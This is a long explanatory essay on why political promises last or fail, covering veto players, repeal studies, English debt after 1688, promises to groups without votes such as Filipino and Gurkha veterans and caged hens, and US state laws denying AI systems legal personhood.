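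Veto players can come to agree even if no election replaces them. The House passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by a large majority and voted to repeal it by a similar one the next year. Both times, Democrats controlled both houses and a Republican was president. In Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement*, an economics teacher calls this the main successful repeal he knows of that does not meet all the conditions political scientists have proposed. Most members of Congress had kept their seats but changed their positions. In the example, this corresponds to an upper house moving from 70 to 50 with the same members.

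A researcher can count veto players in advance but often learns their positions only from how they vote, so using veto player theory to predict durability risks the same circular reasoning as Patashnik's argument.

The attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act show that a veto can protect a law, but only while the president supports it. In January 2016 Barack Obama vetoed a repeal bill that Republicans had passed through both houses using reconciliation. In July 2017, when Donald Trump would have signed a similar bill, it failed in the Senate by 45 votes to 55. Six Republican senators who had voted for the earlier bill voted against this one. Their earlier votes had carried little political risk because they knew Obama would stop the bill.

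The veto had protected the law while it gained the defenders who helped save it in 2017. Even temporary hurdles can therefore be valuable, provided that the policy gains supporters while they last. The extra time will not help a promise whose beneficiaries cannot form a constituency.

### What the statistics show

Several studies test these ideas on large numbers of laws and programmes. Most use survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Researchers follow each law from the year it passes and estimate how changes in political conditions affect its chance of ending in the next year. Laws still in force when the study ends count as having survived at least that long.

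*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead (2015), identifies 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. They found that repeals come in bursts, which occur when the majority party is united and when it has just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did after the 1994 elections.

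Their model broadly supports the veto player theory. They report in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* that repeal becomes more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed a law, and less likely the further apart the House and Senate are. In the pension example, the first factor corresponds to the upper house moving from 70 to 50, and the second to the distance between 40 and 70.

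Party unity matters as well, and counting each party as a single player with a single ideal policy misses this. By that count, the Republican party was the only veto player left in 2017. But it could lose only two senators and still repeal the Affordable Care Act, so any three who objected effectively had a veto. *Congress in Reverse*, by Ragusa and Birkhead, attributes the law's survival to the party's disagreements.

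Repeals are rare, so the results rest on only 89 events, and the count leaves out cuts, drift and non-enforcement. Studies of smaller programmes give a better idea of how often promises end in practice. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman argued that government organisations are almost immortal, and *The Quest for Durability* cites him as the source of the view that policies in general are too. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tested that view on every federal domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, separating programmes that ended from those that Congress reorganised. It found that both outcomes were common and that budgets also changed substantially.

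Berry and his co-authors found that a Congress is most likely to restructure, cut or kill a programme when its party composition differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. The House, Senate and president all had to approve new laws throughout the period, so the number of institutional veto players cannot explain why some programmes died and others survived. The policy positions of the people in those institutions explain this better.

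Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long major US laws last before Congress amends them. Laws passed under divided government, or by a House and Senate that disagreed, tended to be amended sooner than laws passed by strong, united coalitions. This is surprising if one expects a compromise to last because both sides accepted it. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a united coalition can write a law that entrenches its policy, while politicians who have to compromise cannot. A compromise may also leave awkward questions that somebody has to settle later.

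Maltzman and Shipan's result is hard to reconcile with the view that laws last longer when they have broad support, such as Patashnik and Zelizer's warning about narrow votes. Part of the disagreement may arise because Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law. By that measure, Social Security was unstable in 1939 and 1950, when Congress made it more generous and probably saved it. An unamended law, meanwhile, may be drifting. Their study is good evidence about how long an original bargain stays intact, but it doesn't directly measure whether beneficiaries keep getting what they were promised.

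All three studies are observational. Congress does not choose at random which laws to pass under divided government, and controversial subjects may both produce divided coalitions and attract amendments. All three studies still find that later politics affects whether a law survives, even in a country with unusually many institutional hurdles.

Executive orders, which are written instructions from the US president to the government, face almost no hurdles to reversal because the next president can revoke them alone. Sharece Thrower, in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), studied orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that their survival depends partly on the conditions in which a president issues them and partly on later politics, including how far the current president disagrees with the one who signed the order. Since 1993, every president who succeeded one from the other party has reversed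 the presidential rule on whether foreign organisations that provide or promote abortions can receive American family-planning money.

Other orders last much longer. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which prohibited federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take active steps to hire fairly. In 1985 some of Ronald Reagan's advisers wanted to weaken it, but other members of his cabinet objected, and so did the National Association of Manufacturers, whose members had already built their hiring systems around the order. Reagan left it unchanged. The order lasted almost sixty years, through five Republican presidents who could have ended it with a signature, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its defenders had preserved it without the help of any formal hurdle, so nothing prevented its repeal once a president no longer cared about their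 objections.

### England's debt after 1688

The credibility of a government's promise to repay its debts is easy to measure, because lenders charge higher interest when they doubt it. Historians and political scientists have used interest rates to study whether institutional hurdles or political representation made the English government's promises credible.

The most influential argument for hurdles is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings, who ruled for most of the seventeenth century, forced wealthy subjects to lend, delayed repayment and changed the terms afterwards. In 1672 Charles II suspended repayment of about £1.3 million, most of it owed to London bankers, without needing anyone else's agreement. Many of the lenders were never fully repaid.

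In the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took much more control over public money. The Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament's consent. Parliament began to assign particular taxes to pay the interest on long-term loans, and from 1694 the Bank of England managed much of the lending. From the early eighteenth century, the Crown also could not dismiss judges just for decisions it disliked. North and Weingast argue that a king who wanted to default now needed Parliament's agreement, so lenders had good reason to trust him. Parliament could not easily abuse its new power either, because it still needed the Crown and faced independent courts.

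Their main evidence is how much the government could borrow. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 (2–3% of national income) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (about 40%). England was at war with France for most of those years, which explains why the government wanted more money, but not why people were willing to lend so much to a government that had recently defaulted. Interest rates also fell, from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

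David Stasavage accepts that the constitution changed but doubts that this was enough to protect the government's lenders. In *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) and later work, he argues that Parliament's veto protected lenders only if the majority in Parliament wanted to pay them. Relatively few people had lent the government money. Most members were landowners, who had an obvious reason not to pay because the land tax funded much of the debt.

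Stasavage argues that the Whig party protected the lenders. Many of London's financiers were Whigs, but they were a minority even within the party. They were allied with aristocratic landowners and with Protestants outside the Church of England, who cared about religious toleration, the war against France and keeping a Catholic off the throne. Whig landowners needed the financiers' support on these issues and, in return, were willing to pay taxes to service the debt. The rival Tory party relied more on country gentlemen, who resented both the land tax and the people who profited from it.

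If Stasavage is right, borrowing costs should have depended on which party was in power, even though the constitution stayed the same, and he found that they did. Interest rates did not fall steadily after 1688, and they were generally lower when the Whigs were in control. In 1710 directors of the Bank of England personally warned Queen Anne that replacing her Whig ministers would damage the government's credit. She replaced them anyway, the Tories won the election that autumn, and the Bank's share price fell. Borrowing became reliably cheap only after 1715, when the Whigs began several decades of almost uninterrupted power.

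This evidence fits Stasavage's account better than North and Weingast's, but it is weaker than it first appears. Control passed between the parties only a few times, and other things were happening at each change. In 1710 the country was fighting an expensive war. Some Tories sympathised with James II's exiled son, who might have refused to honour debts incurred by those who had deposed his father. Lenders who sold when the Tories won may have feared that the constitution itself would fall, which would fit North and Weingast's theory well. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) also found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about forty years after 1688, which they attribute partly to wars and political instability.

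The Tories did not default between 1710 and 1714. In 1711 they created the South Sea Company, which took over about £9 million of short-term government debt by giving the lenders shares in exchange, though the lenders had to wait for their money. Institutional hurdles may have helped get the lenders paid by a party that disliked them, or the Tories may only have wanted to be able to borrow again.

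The two accounts can be combined. Before 1688, the king could default without asking Parliament, so financiers could have lost their money even if they had friends there. After 1688, Parliament could refuse to allow a default, and the Whigs gave it a reason to refuse. In the pension example, the Glorious Revolution corresponds to adding a second house, and the Whig coalition corresponds to keeping that house at 70.

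French history gives some support to this combined view. French kings defaulted repeatedly in the eighteenth century, as North and Weingast would expect of rulers with few constraints. But an assembly would not necessarily have protected lenders. In 1715 the Duke of Saint-Simon urged the regent to summon the Estates General, the national assembly, to take responsibility for repudiating the royal debt. In 1797, after the revolution, the two-chamber legislature that was supposed to restrain the government cancelled most of the value of two-thirds of the public debt, and many lenders lost most of their money. The government had purged its opponents from both chambers a few weeks earlier, so this was not a fair test of a legislature's independence.

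## What happens to promises made to those without votes?

Many of the financiers who lent to the English government after 1688 could vote, and some sat in Parliament. Most adults in Britain could not vote until 1918, so they could not vote out a government that broke a promise to them.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that this problem explains why rich minorities gave poorer people the vote, even though they could expect poorer voters to tax them. On this account, the rich feared revolution, and a promise of future help would not have calmed anybody because the rich would have had no reason to keep it once the danger had passed.

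### Why the vote makes a promise believable

In their model, a rich elite holds power and a poorer majority has no vote. In most periods the majority can do nothing about this. Occasionally, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war, it can threaten a revolution that would destroy part of the country's wealth and give the majority the rest. The elite can then tax itself and pay the majority for as long as the threat lasts, or it can extend the vote, after which the majority sets the taxes.

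In a simplified version, the elite pays the majority an amount T in any year when the majority can threaten revolt, and nothing in other years. The chance of a threat is 0.1 each year. The discount factor is 0.9, so the majority values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today.

A majority that can threaten revolt this year gets T now and expects an average of 0.1T in each later year. The later years are worth 0.1T × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.9T, so the elite's promise is worth 1.9T in total. With permanent voting power, the majority would get T every year, which is worth 10T. If a revolt is worth 5T, the elite can prevent it by granting the vote but not by making the promise.

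If the chance of a threat is 0.5 instead, the later years are worth 4.5T and the promise is worth 5.5T, so the majority accepts the payments and the elite keeps power. This happens whenever the chance is above about 0.44.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a majority that can often threaten revolt is less likely to get the vote than one that rarely can. They use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France extended the vote. German workers could believe that the payments would continue because their party would still be there the next year.

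The timing of reform is harder to predict than the basic example suggests. Suppose the chance of a threat is 0.1, but the majority expects to get the vote the next time it can threaten revolt. Accepting T now and waiting is then worth about 5.7T, more than revolting is worth. The elite could delay reform with one payment, and it would be tempted to do the same at the next crisis, until the majority stopped believing that the vote was coming. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later published a correction to their paper's main proposition.

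They also assume that nobody can take the vote away again. They accept that coups happen, but argue that it is costly to exclude people who have already formed parties. Yet France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote from 2.8 million men through new restrictions in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. In the example, a 10% chance each year of losing the vote for good would reduce its value from 10T to about 5.3T, barely enough to prevent the revolt.

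The British evidence for the theory is quite good. After two decades of riots, Prime Minister Earl Grey introduced the reform that became the 1832 Reform Act, and he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Reformers tried again in the calmer 1850s, but the House of Commons was mostly hostile. After a sharp downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed the 1867 Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War accounts for some of that.

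Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany.

Other explanations probably account for part of the story. The elite's values may have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these contributed, especially to votes for women. A more awkward objection appears in the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, which cites later research finding that states could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. If so, the elite never really had the option of paying the majority, and the model explains a choice that nobody faced. (An elite might also have avoided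 building a tax system that poorer voters could later use against it.)

The basic logic still applies to any group whose bargaining power is temporary. If there is no chance of a future threat, the promise is worth only what the group receives immediately. Soldiers are a good example, because a state needs them badly during a war and much less afterwards.

### Filipino veterans

The Philippines was still under American rule when the Second World War began. On 26 July 1941 Franklin Roosevelt brought its armed forces under American command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Filipino Veterans’ Benefits*. More than 250,000 Filipinos fought for the United States. Their only representative in Congress was a resident commissioner, who could speak in the House but not vote.

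In 1946, shortly before the Philippines became independent, Congress passed two Rescission Acts, under which the service of most of these soldiers did not count as active service for nearly all American laws (M-VETS, *From Corregidor To Congress’ Corridors*, 2019). Most of them could still claim compensation for death or disability, but at half the American rate. Officials had estimated that full benefits would eventually cost roughly $3 billion. Harry Truman signed the first Act but said the United States still had a moral obligation to the veterans.

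People disagree about what the United States had promised. M-VETS, a law school clinic for veterans, writes that Roosevelt promised the Filipino soldiers benefits. At a 1998 U.S. House hearing, however, members learned that neither Army historians nor the Congressional Research Service could find a document in which Roosevelt or General Douglas MacArthur promised full benefits. A small group of Filipino veterans did receive full benefits because they had served in a different category. The other veterans' claim was therefore easier to dispute than a pension entitlement, though Congress would not have needed the Rescission Acts unless it thought the soldiers had some claim under existing law.

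For decades the veterans had little influence in Washington. Most lived in a foreign country, and the United States no longer needed them as soldiers. In 1990 Congress made it easier for them to become American citizens, and thousands moved to the United States. Some could now vote, and their relatives and Filipino-American organisations campaigned with them. EBSCO's *Filipino Veterans' movement* describes demonstrations in the late 1990s in support of a bill to give the veterans equal benefits.

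In 2009 Congress created a fund for one-time payments of $15,000 to veterans who were American citizens and $9,000 to those who were not, according to Positively Filipino's *The 1946 Rescission Acts*. The initial $198 million was a tiny fraction of the 1946 estimate, even before adjusting for inflation, partly because most of the veterans had died. The government also rejected more than half of the applications, often because it could not find the applicant's name in its wartime records.

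The settlement did not restore equal treatment. Most of the veterans never received compensation equal to Americans', according to a statement in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (2026). *Bipartisan bill seeks to restore full benefits to Filipino WWII veterans* reports on a later attempt to fix this, when an estimated 10,000 of the veterans were still alive.

### Legal immigrants

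The 1996 law that abolished AFDC also cut off most legal immigrants from food stamps and from Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which pays cash to poor people who are old or disabled. Legal immigrants had been eligible on much the same terms as citizens. The law applied even to people already receiving benefits. Congress expected the immigrant provisions to save about $24 billion over six years, more than two-fifths of the law's total savings.

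Supporters of the cut argued that immigrants had come on the understanding that they would support themselves or their sponsors would support them. This argument was reasonable for new arrivals, who could consider the rule before moving, but weaker for an 80-year-old who had been in the country for twenty years and was about to lose her only income.

Legal immigrants could not vote in federal elections, but many had children or spouses who could. They could also become voters, and more than a million people became citizens in fiscal year 1996. That surge had begun before the welfare law passed, so the cuts were only one reason for it. Governors of both parties lobbied Congress because elderly people who lost SSI would turn to states and counties for help. Newspapers and television ran stories about frail people who had received letters warning that their payments would stop. Bill Clinton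 had criticised this part of the law when he signed it and said he would try to change it.

Congress began to reverse the cuts within a year, before most of the SSI cuts had taken effect. The 1997 budget law let immigrants who were already receiving SSI keep it, and let others who had been in the country when the 1996 law passed claim it if they later became disabled. This cost roughly $11 billion over five years. In 1998 Congress restored food stamps to some immigrant children, older people and disabled people, and in 2002 it restored them to more immigrants.

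Most immigrants who arrived after August 1996 remained excluded from SSI. Unlike current recipients, they had no relatives to campaign for them, because nobody knew yet who they would be. The restoration has not been entirely secure either, since the 2025 budget law ended Medicaid and food assistance for many refugees and people who had been granted asylum.

### Gurkha veterans

Britain has recruited soldiers from Nepal, known as Gurkhas, since the early nineteenth century. Nepal is not in the Commonwealth, so its citizens cannot vote in British general elections even if they live in Britain. In 2004 the British government allowed Gurkhas to settle in Britain if they had retired since July 1997, when their brigade moved its base there from Hong Kong. Most of those who had retired earlier could not.

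No law had promised the older veterans a right to settle. Their supporters argued that Britain owed them a debt of honour, so this case concerns a moral claim rather than an explicit commitment. In September 2008 the High Court ruled the government's policy on these veterans unlawful, and in April 2009 the government issued new criteria. The Home Office said that about 4,300 more veterans would qualify, while campaigners put the number at about 100.

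On 29 April the House of Commons voted 267 to 246 for a Liberal Democrat motion that all Gurkhas should have an equal right to settle. The motion did not bind the government, but governments with a majority rarely lose such votes, and a general election was due within about a year. The actress Joanna Lumley, whose father had served with the Gurkhas, led the public campaign and pressed the immigration minister in front of television cameras. On 21 May the home secretary announced that any Gurkha with at least four years' service could settle.

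Ministers had warned that this might cost up to £1.4 billion a year if every eligible veteran came with his family, but they accepted the risk within a month of losing the vote. The defeat embarrassed them immediately, whereas the estimate was uncertain and any cost would build up gradually through spending on schools, hospitals and benefits.

The same veterans had much less success with pensions. Gurkhas who retired before July 1997 receive far smaller pensions than British soldiers of the same rank and length of service. The government has defended the difference by saying that it designed their pensions for life in Nepal, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in its favour in 2016. Some veterans went on hunger strike near Downing Street in 2021. The public sympathised with the veterans in both campaigns, but equal pensions would have cost the Ministry of Defence a definite amount,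 and no parliamentary vote forced ministers to decide quickly.

### Recipients of American aid

A farmer in Malawi or an HIV patient in Uganda cannot vote in American elections, and such people usually have too few relatives who are US citizens to influence Congress. At the start of 2025, their aid was backed by spending laws, contracts with the organisations that delivered it, and a record of continuity. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had lasted since 2003 under presidents of both parties and was supporting treatment for about 20 million people.

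On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. The State Department then told organisations to stop work, but later issued waivers for some life-saving programmes. By March the administration had cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency. In July USAID stopped operating as a separate agency, and Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved.

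At least at first, these events resembled non-enforcement more than repeal. Officials stopped spending the money while the spending laws were still in force. Congress did not have to vote until July, and by then many clinics had closed and their staff had left.

The $8 billion was about a tenth of one per cent of a year's federal spending. Aid recipients had so little political influence that even a small saving was enough reason to cut the aid. The administration also regarded much of the spending as wasteful or contrary to its views, so ending it was partly a goal in itself. Surveys have regularly found that Americans overestimate foreign aid's share of the federal budget, with an average guess of around a quarter when the true figure is about 1%.

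Aid did have American allies, including charities, universities, contractors and farmers who sold grain for food aid. In March the Supreme Court left in place an order that the government pay contractors and charities for work they had already done. Aid groups were less successful when they asked the courts to make the government fund future work. In September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion, days before the legal authority to spend it expired. Some farm-state Republicans proposed moving the main food aid programme to the Department of Agriculture, which would have protected the grain purchases.

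PEPFAR did better than most programmes. Republican senators insisted on removing a $400 million cut to it from the July bill, and much of its treatment work continued. The programme had long-standing support among evangelical Christians, and members of Congress could point to the millions of people it was keeping alive. Even so, some patients missed months of treatment because of the January pause.

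### Caged farm animals

Governments also make promises about beneficiaries who do not know the promise exists. Animals, for example, benefit in practice from EU law. EU rules restrict cages for hens, sows and calves, and according to the European Commission's *What the EU does*, 360 million laying hens and 12 million sows have better lives as a result. The EU's treaties recognise animals as sentient and require its institutions to "pay full regard" to their welfare.

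Animal welfare law does not usually give an animal rights of its own. It mostly places duties on people, and officials decide whether to enforce them. In 2022, for instance, New York's highest court ruled five to two that an advocacy group could not use habeas corpus, a remedy for unlawful detention, to free an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo. Cruelty laws still protected Happy, but she had no right to freedom that someone else could assert for her.

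In 2018 campaigners began End the Cage Age, a European citizens' initiative. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has to consider this type of petition once it has a million signatures and enough support in at least seven countries. About 1.4 million people signed this one. On 30 June 2021 the Commission announced that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on cages for all the species in the petition. It said the details would depend on scientific advice, an impact assessment and a public consultation, and it promised farmers financial support.

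The deadline passed without a proposal. In February 2024 the Commission wrote to the organisers that it still intended to act but needed more time. It gave no new date. The organisers sued the next month. Reports of lobbying by large agricultural interests led them to ask for access to the Commission's file, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*.

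On 25 November 2026 the General Court of the European Union, in *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to set a new timetable. The court's reasons concerned people. Without a timetable, citizens could not take an informed part in public debate, and the European Parliament could not assess what the Commission was doing. The organisers won because the Commission had infringed their rights as citizens, and the judgment does not require it to ban cages. The court also refused them access to the file.

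The Commission has a duty to set a timetable only while it still intends to act. According to UA.News' *EU court finds Commission inactive on cage ban*, which relays a Politico report, the court set no deadline, and the Commission could avoid the duty by formally withdrawing its pledge. The ruling still makes quiet delay harder, because the Commission now has to name a date or publicly abandon a popular pledge. The group that led the case says the Commission has confirmed in writing that it does not plan to abandon it.

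The Commission had begun to act before the ruling. In July 2026 it published a livestock farming strategy that included phasing out cages for hens and chickens, as Animal Equality (2026) reported. It planned to present a proposal for hens on 9 December and one for breeding sows in the second quarter of 2027, according to Infobae's *El fin de las jaulas en las granjas, cada vez más cerca* (2026). It had no dates for the rabbits, quail, ducks, geese and calves that the petition also covers. The hen proposal was still only a leaked draft when the Austrian campaign group VGT protested in Vienna on 3 December (VGT, 2026).

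The draft would give existing egg farms twelve years to remove their cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. If the law came into force in 2028, the deadline would be 2040, nineteen years after the pledge. New and refurbished farms would have to be cage-free within one year. About 135 million hens, just over a third of the EU's flock, were in cages in 2025.

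The draft estimates that the whole package would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, including 0.1 cent for ending the killing of male chicks. Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more if farmers passed on exactly that cost. Each egg farmer who still uses cages faces a much larger loss, because they have to replace their buildings, and these farmers are much easier to organise than egg eaters.

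Some of these farmers bought their cages to comply with the last reform. In 1999 the EU banned the barren battery cage from 2012 but allowed larger "enriched" cages with a nest and a perch. Many farms invested in these and now have a reason to oppose a full ban. Still, the 1999 reform did eventually take effect, although more than a dozen countries missed the deadline and the EU's highest court ruled against Italy and Greece for failing to enforce it. Farms that have already given up cages may also become allies of a full ban, since they would benefit if their competitors had to bear the same costs. Some of them joined a protest in Brussels in March 2026 (The Brussels Times, *End of Cage Age*, 2026).

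The leaked draft may also contain a loophole in one of its promises. VGT says farms could keep killing male chicks if they are fed to other captive animals. Austria's existing ban has a similar exception, and according to VGT, most male chicks there still die soon after hatching.

### How the cases compare

| Group | What the government promised | Who spoke for the group | What breaking the promise saved | What happened |
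|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino veterans | Disputed, but existing law would have covered them | A non-voting commissioner, later veterans' groups and Filipino-American voters | Roughly $3 billion over time | One-time payments after 63 years |
| Legal immigrants | Benefits on nearly the same terms as citizens | Citizen relatives, governors, charities, the president | About $24 billion over six years | Congress restored nearly half the money within a year, mainly for people already in the country |
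| Gurkha veterans | No explicit promise, but a claimed debt of honour | Lawyers, a celebrity, opposition parties and Labour rebels | Up to £1.4 billion a year, on the government's estimate | Right to settle in 2009, but unequal pensions remain |
| Recipients of US aid | Approved spending and existing contracts | Charities, contractors, farmers, some senators | About $8 billion in the July 2025 cuts | Most programmes ended, while HIV treatment partly survived |
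| Caged animals | A proposed ban by the end of 2023 | Petitioners, welfare groups, some cage-free farmers | Farmers' conversion costs, postponed | No formal proposal by early December 2026, and a twelve-year transition in the draft |

Public sympathy helped most when supporters could use it at a particular moment. Gurkhas and Filipino veterans had similar claims, since both had fought for a country that later treated them worse than its own soldiers. Gurkhas won settlement soon after their supporters obtained a court ruling and then a parliamentary vote, which forced ministers to defend their position in public. Most Americans in 1946 would probably have sympathised with Filipino soldiers, but the soldiers lived across the Pacific, and Congress cut their benefits through spending bills that few voters would have read.

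Politicians also risk little by expressing sympathy. Truman recognised a moral obligation but still signed the law. The Commission has repeatedly confirmed that it intends to ban cages. Schneider and Ingram would expect this treatment for groups that the public likes but politicians do not fear. A group with votes and a poor reputation can do just as badly, as AFDC recipients did.

Proxies made more difference than sympathy alone, but it mattered what they could lose or demand. Governors defended legal immigrants because their own budgets would have had to replace the federal money. Citizen relatives shared a family, and in some cases a household, with the people losing benefits. In both cases the proxy's interest was very close to the beneficiary's.

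The interests of aid contractors were further from those of patients. The contractors could sue over unpaid bills, but winning did nothing for a patient who needed medicine the following month. The End the Cage Age organisers wanted what the animals needed, as far as anyone can tell, but they could enforce only their own right to a timetable. None of the five groups had a public guardian with a legal duty to speak for it, which is one proposal for representing AI systems.

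The size of the saving predicts the results less well than one might expect. Congress reversed about half of a very large cut for immigrants, but the administration ended aid programmes that cost very little. Weighing the saving against the harm a group can do to the government in return explains how this is possible, because aid recipients could do almost none. The saving does seem to matter when the same group makes two claims. Gurkhas won the right to settle, which had an uncertain and gradual cost, but lost on pensions, where the government could calculate the bill.

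A group without votes is especially vulnerable to delay, and repaying the money later does not undo the harm. The number of Filipino veterans fell every year, so waiting reduced the cost of compensating them. A commercial laying hen usually lives for less than two years, so no hen caged when the Commission made its pledge will benefit from it. For a patient on HIV treatment, a delay of a few months can do permanent harm.

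Delay can help a group that gains political resources over time. Legal immigrants could become citizens, and some Filipino veterans did so after 1990. Citizenship mattered in 2009, when Congress gave Filipino veterans who were citizens two-thirds more than non-citizens for the same wartime service, though members could defend the gap by pointing to the lower cost of living in the Philippines. Animals will never vote, but the number of cage-free farmers with an interest in a ban on cages can grow.

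### What five cases cannot show

These five cases are well known because something went wrong or because a campaign succeeded. Governments also keep promises to people without votes, and hardly anyone notices. The United States pays Social Security pensions to many foreign workers who never became citizens and have returned home. They are covered by the same law as tens of millions of American voters, which may protect them better than any of the allies in the table. Leaving out such cases makes promises to non-voters look more fragile than they are.

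Five cases are also too few to separate the explanations, because the groups differ in public sympathy, allies, cost, the kind of promise and the country's institutions. Legal immigrants may have recovered their benefits because governors wanted it, because the economy was strong in 1997, or because their relatives could vote. Knowing the results may also influence judgements of how sympathetic each group was, which is the backwards reasoning that Kreitzer and Smith warned about.

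None of the cases allows a close comparison with voters who received the same promise at the same time. The closest is between Filipino and American veterans, but those groups also differed in nationality, race and distance from Washington. A better study would start with a list of promises made in a given year, including obscure ones, and record each group's allies and each promise's expected cost before tracking the outcomes. Researchers could then compare promises to voters and non-voters without choosing cases by how they ended.

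## What political support do AI systems have today?

AI systems cannot vote, and nobody has collected a million signatures for them, as campaigners did for caged hens. A few American states have passed laws on the legal status of AI systems, and all of those laws restrict it.

### Four exclusion laws

An exclusion law is a statute that bars AI systems from legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Human beings have legal personhood, and corporations, cities and ships can have it too. AI systems have none under current American law, so an exclusion law takes nothing away from them now. Its main effect is to prevent judges, who can develop the law case by case, from someday deciding that an AI system is a person.

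Alexander and Caviola (2026) count 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Four states have enacted one.

| State | Enacted | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | March 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | Leaves the same four categories out of the definition of "person" in the state code |
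| Utah | 2024 | Forbids any government body, including a court, to grant or recognise personhood for AI and ten other kinds of thing |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | Leaves AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines out of the definition of "person" in the state code |

Alexander and Caviola describe all four as bans on AI personhood, which seems too strong for two of them. North Dakota's bill began as a ban that covered even corporations (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*), but legislators replaced it with a definition. Tennessee's sponsors also wanted to exclude AI from the legal meaning of "life", but the enacted version covers only "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's summary. A definition controls how people read statutes that use the word, but it does not stop a later statute from promising something to AI systems by name. Utah's legislature would first have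 to override or repeal the 2024 law, which it could do by an ordinary vote.

Concerns about AI played little part in the early laws denying it legal personhood. Idaho's governor signed the first one eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market lobby, supported the bill as a defence of the right to own animals, natural resources and technology. In Washington state, a legislator introduced a similar bill three months after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights.

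Legislators have also copied from each other. Tony Rost, who runs the group The Harder Problem, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri all use Utah's list of 11 categories excluded from legal personhood. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI with weather, plants, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The lawmakers who voted on it were mostly not debating AI.

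Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin focus on AI and share much of their wording. Missouri's *HB 1746*, for example, would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law and bar them from marriage. Such bills would also stop AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

### Why sponsors want them

Sponsors of the newer bills most often talk about blame. Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma Republican, worries that a company whose self-driving car crashes will blame the AI, and he told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, wants to prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

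Other reasons are religious or concern chatbot relationships. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that the sponsors there cited AI candidates on ballots, AI chief executives and the suicides of people attached to chatbots. It also reports that one sponsor wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has said that only humans bear God's image. He also told WVXU that the bill is less about chatbot marriage than about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions (*AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026)).

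The argument about blame is the most serious, even though no court currently lets a company escape liability by treating its software as a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) argues that AI personhood would make developers harder to sue and add to their political power. On this view, companies would be the main beneficiaries of AI rights.

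Legislators have seen little risk in voting for these bills. Tennessee's bill passed the House by 93 to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026.

These bills have also moved slowly. Oklahoma's had not become law by September, and Wisconsin's did not pass. In November, News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that a ban on AI marriage was one of eight AI bills waiting in a committee. Claggett, who chairs the committee, said none was ready for a vote.

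No state appears to have enacted another exclusion law since September 2026, although few legislatures meet in the autumn. Congress has not passed one. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists federal bills on subjects including sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material and payments for health technology.

### Are the laws premature?

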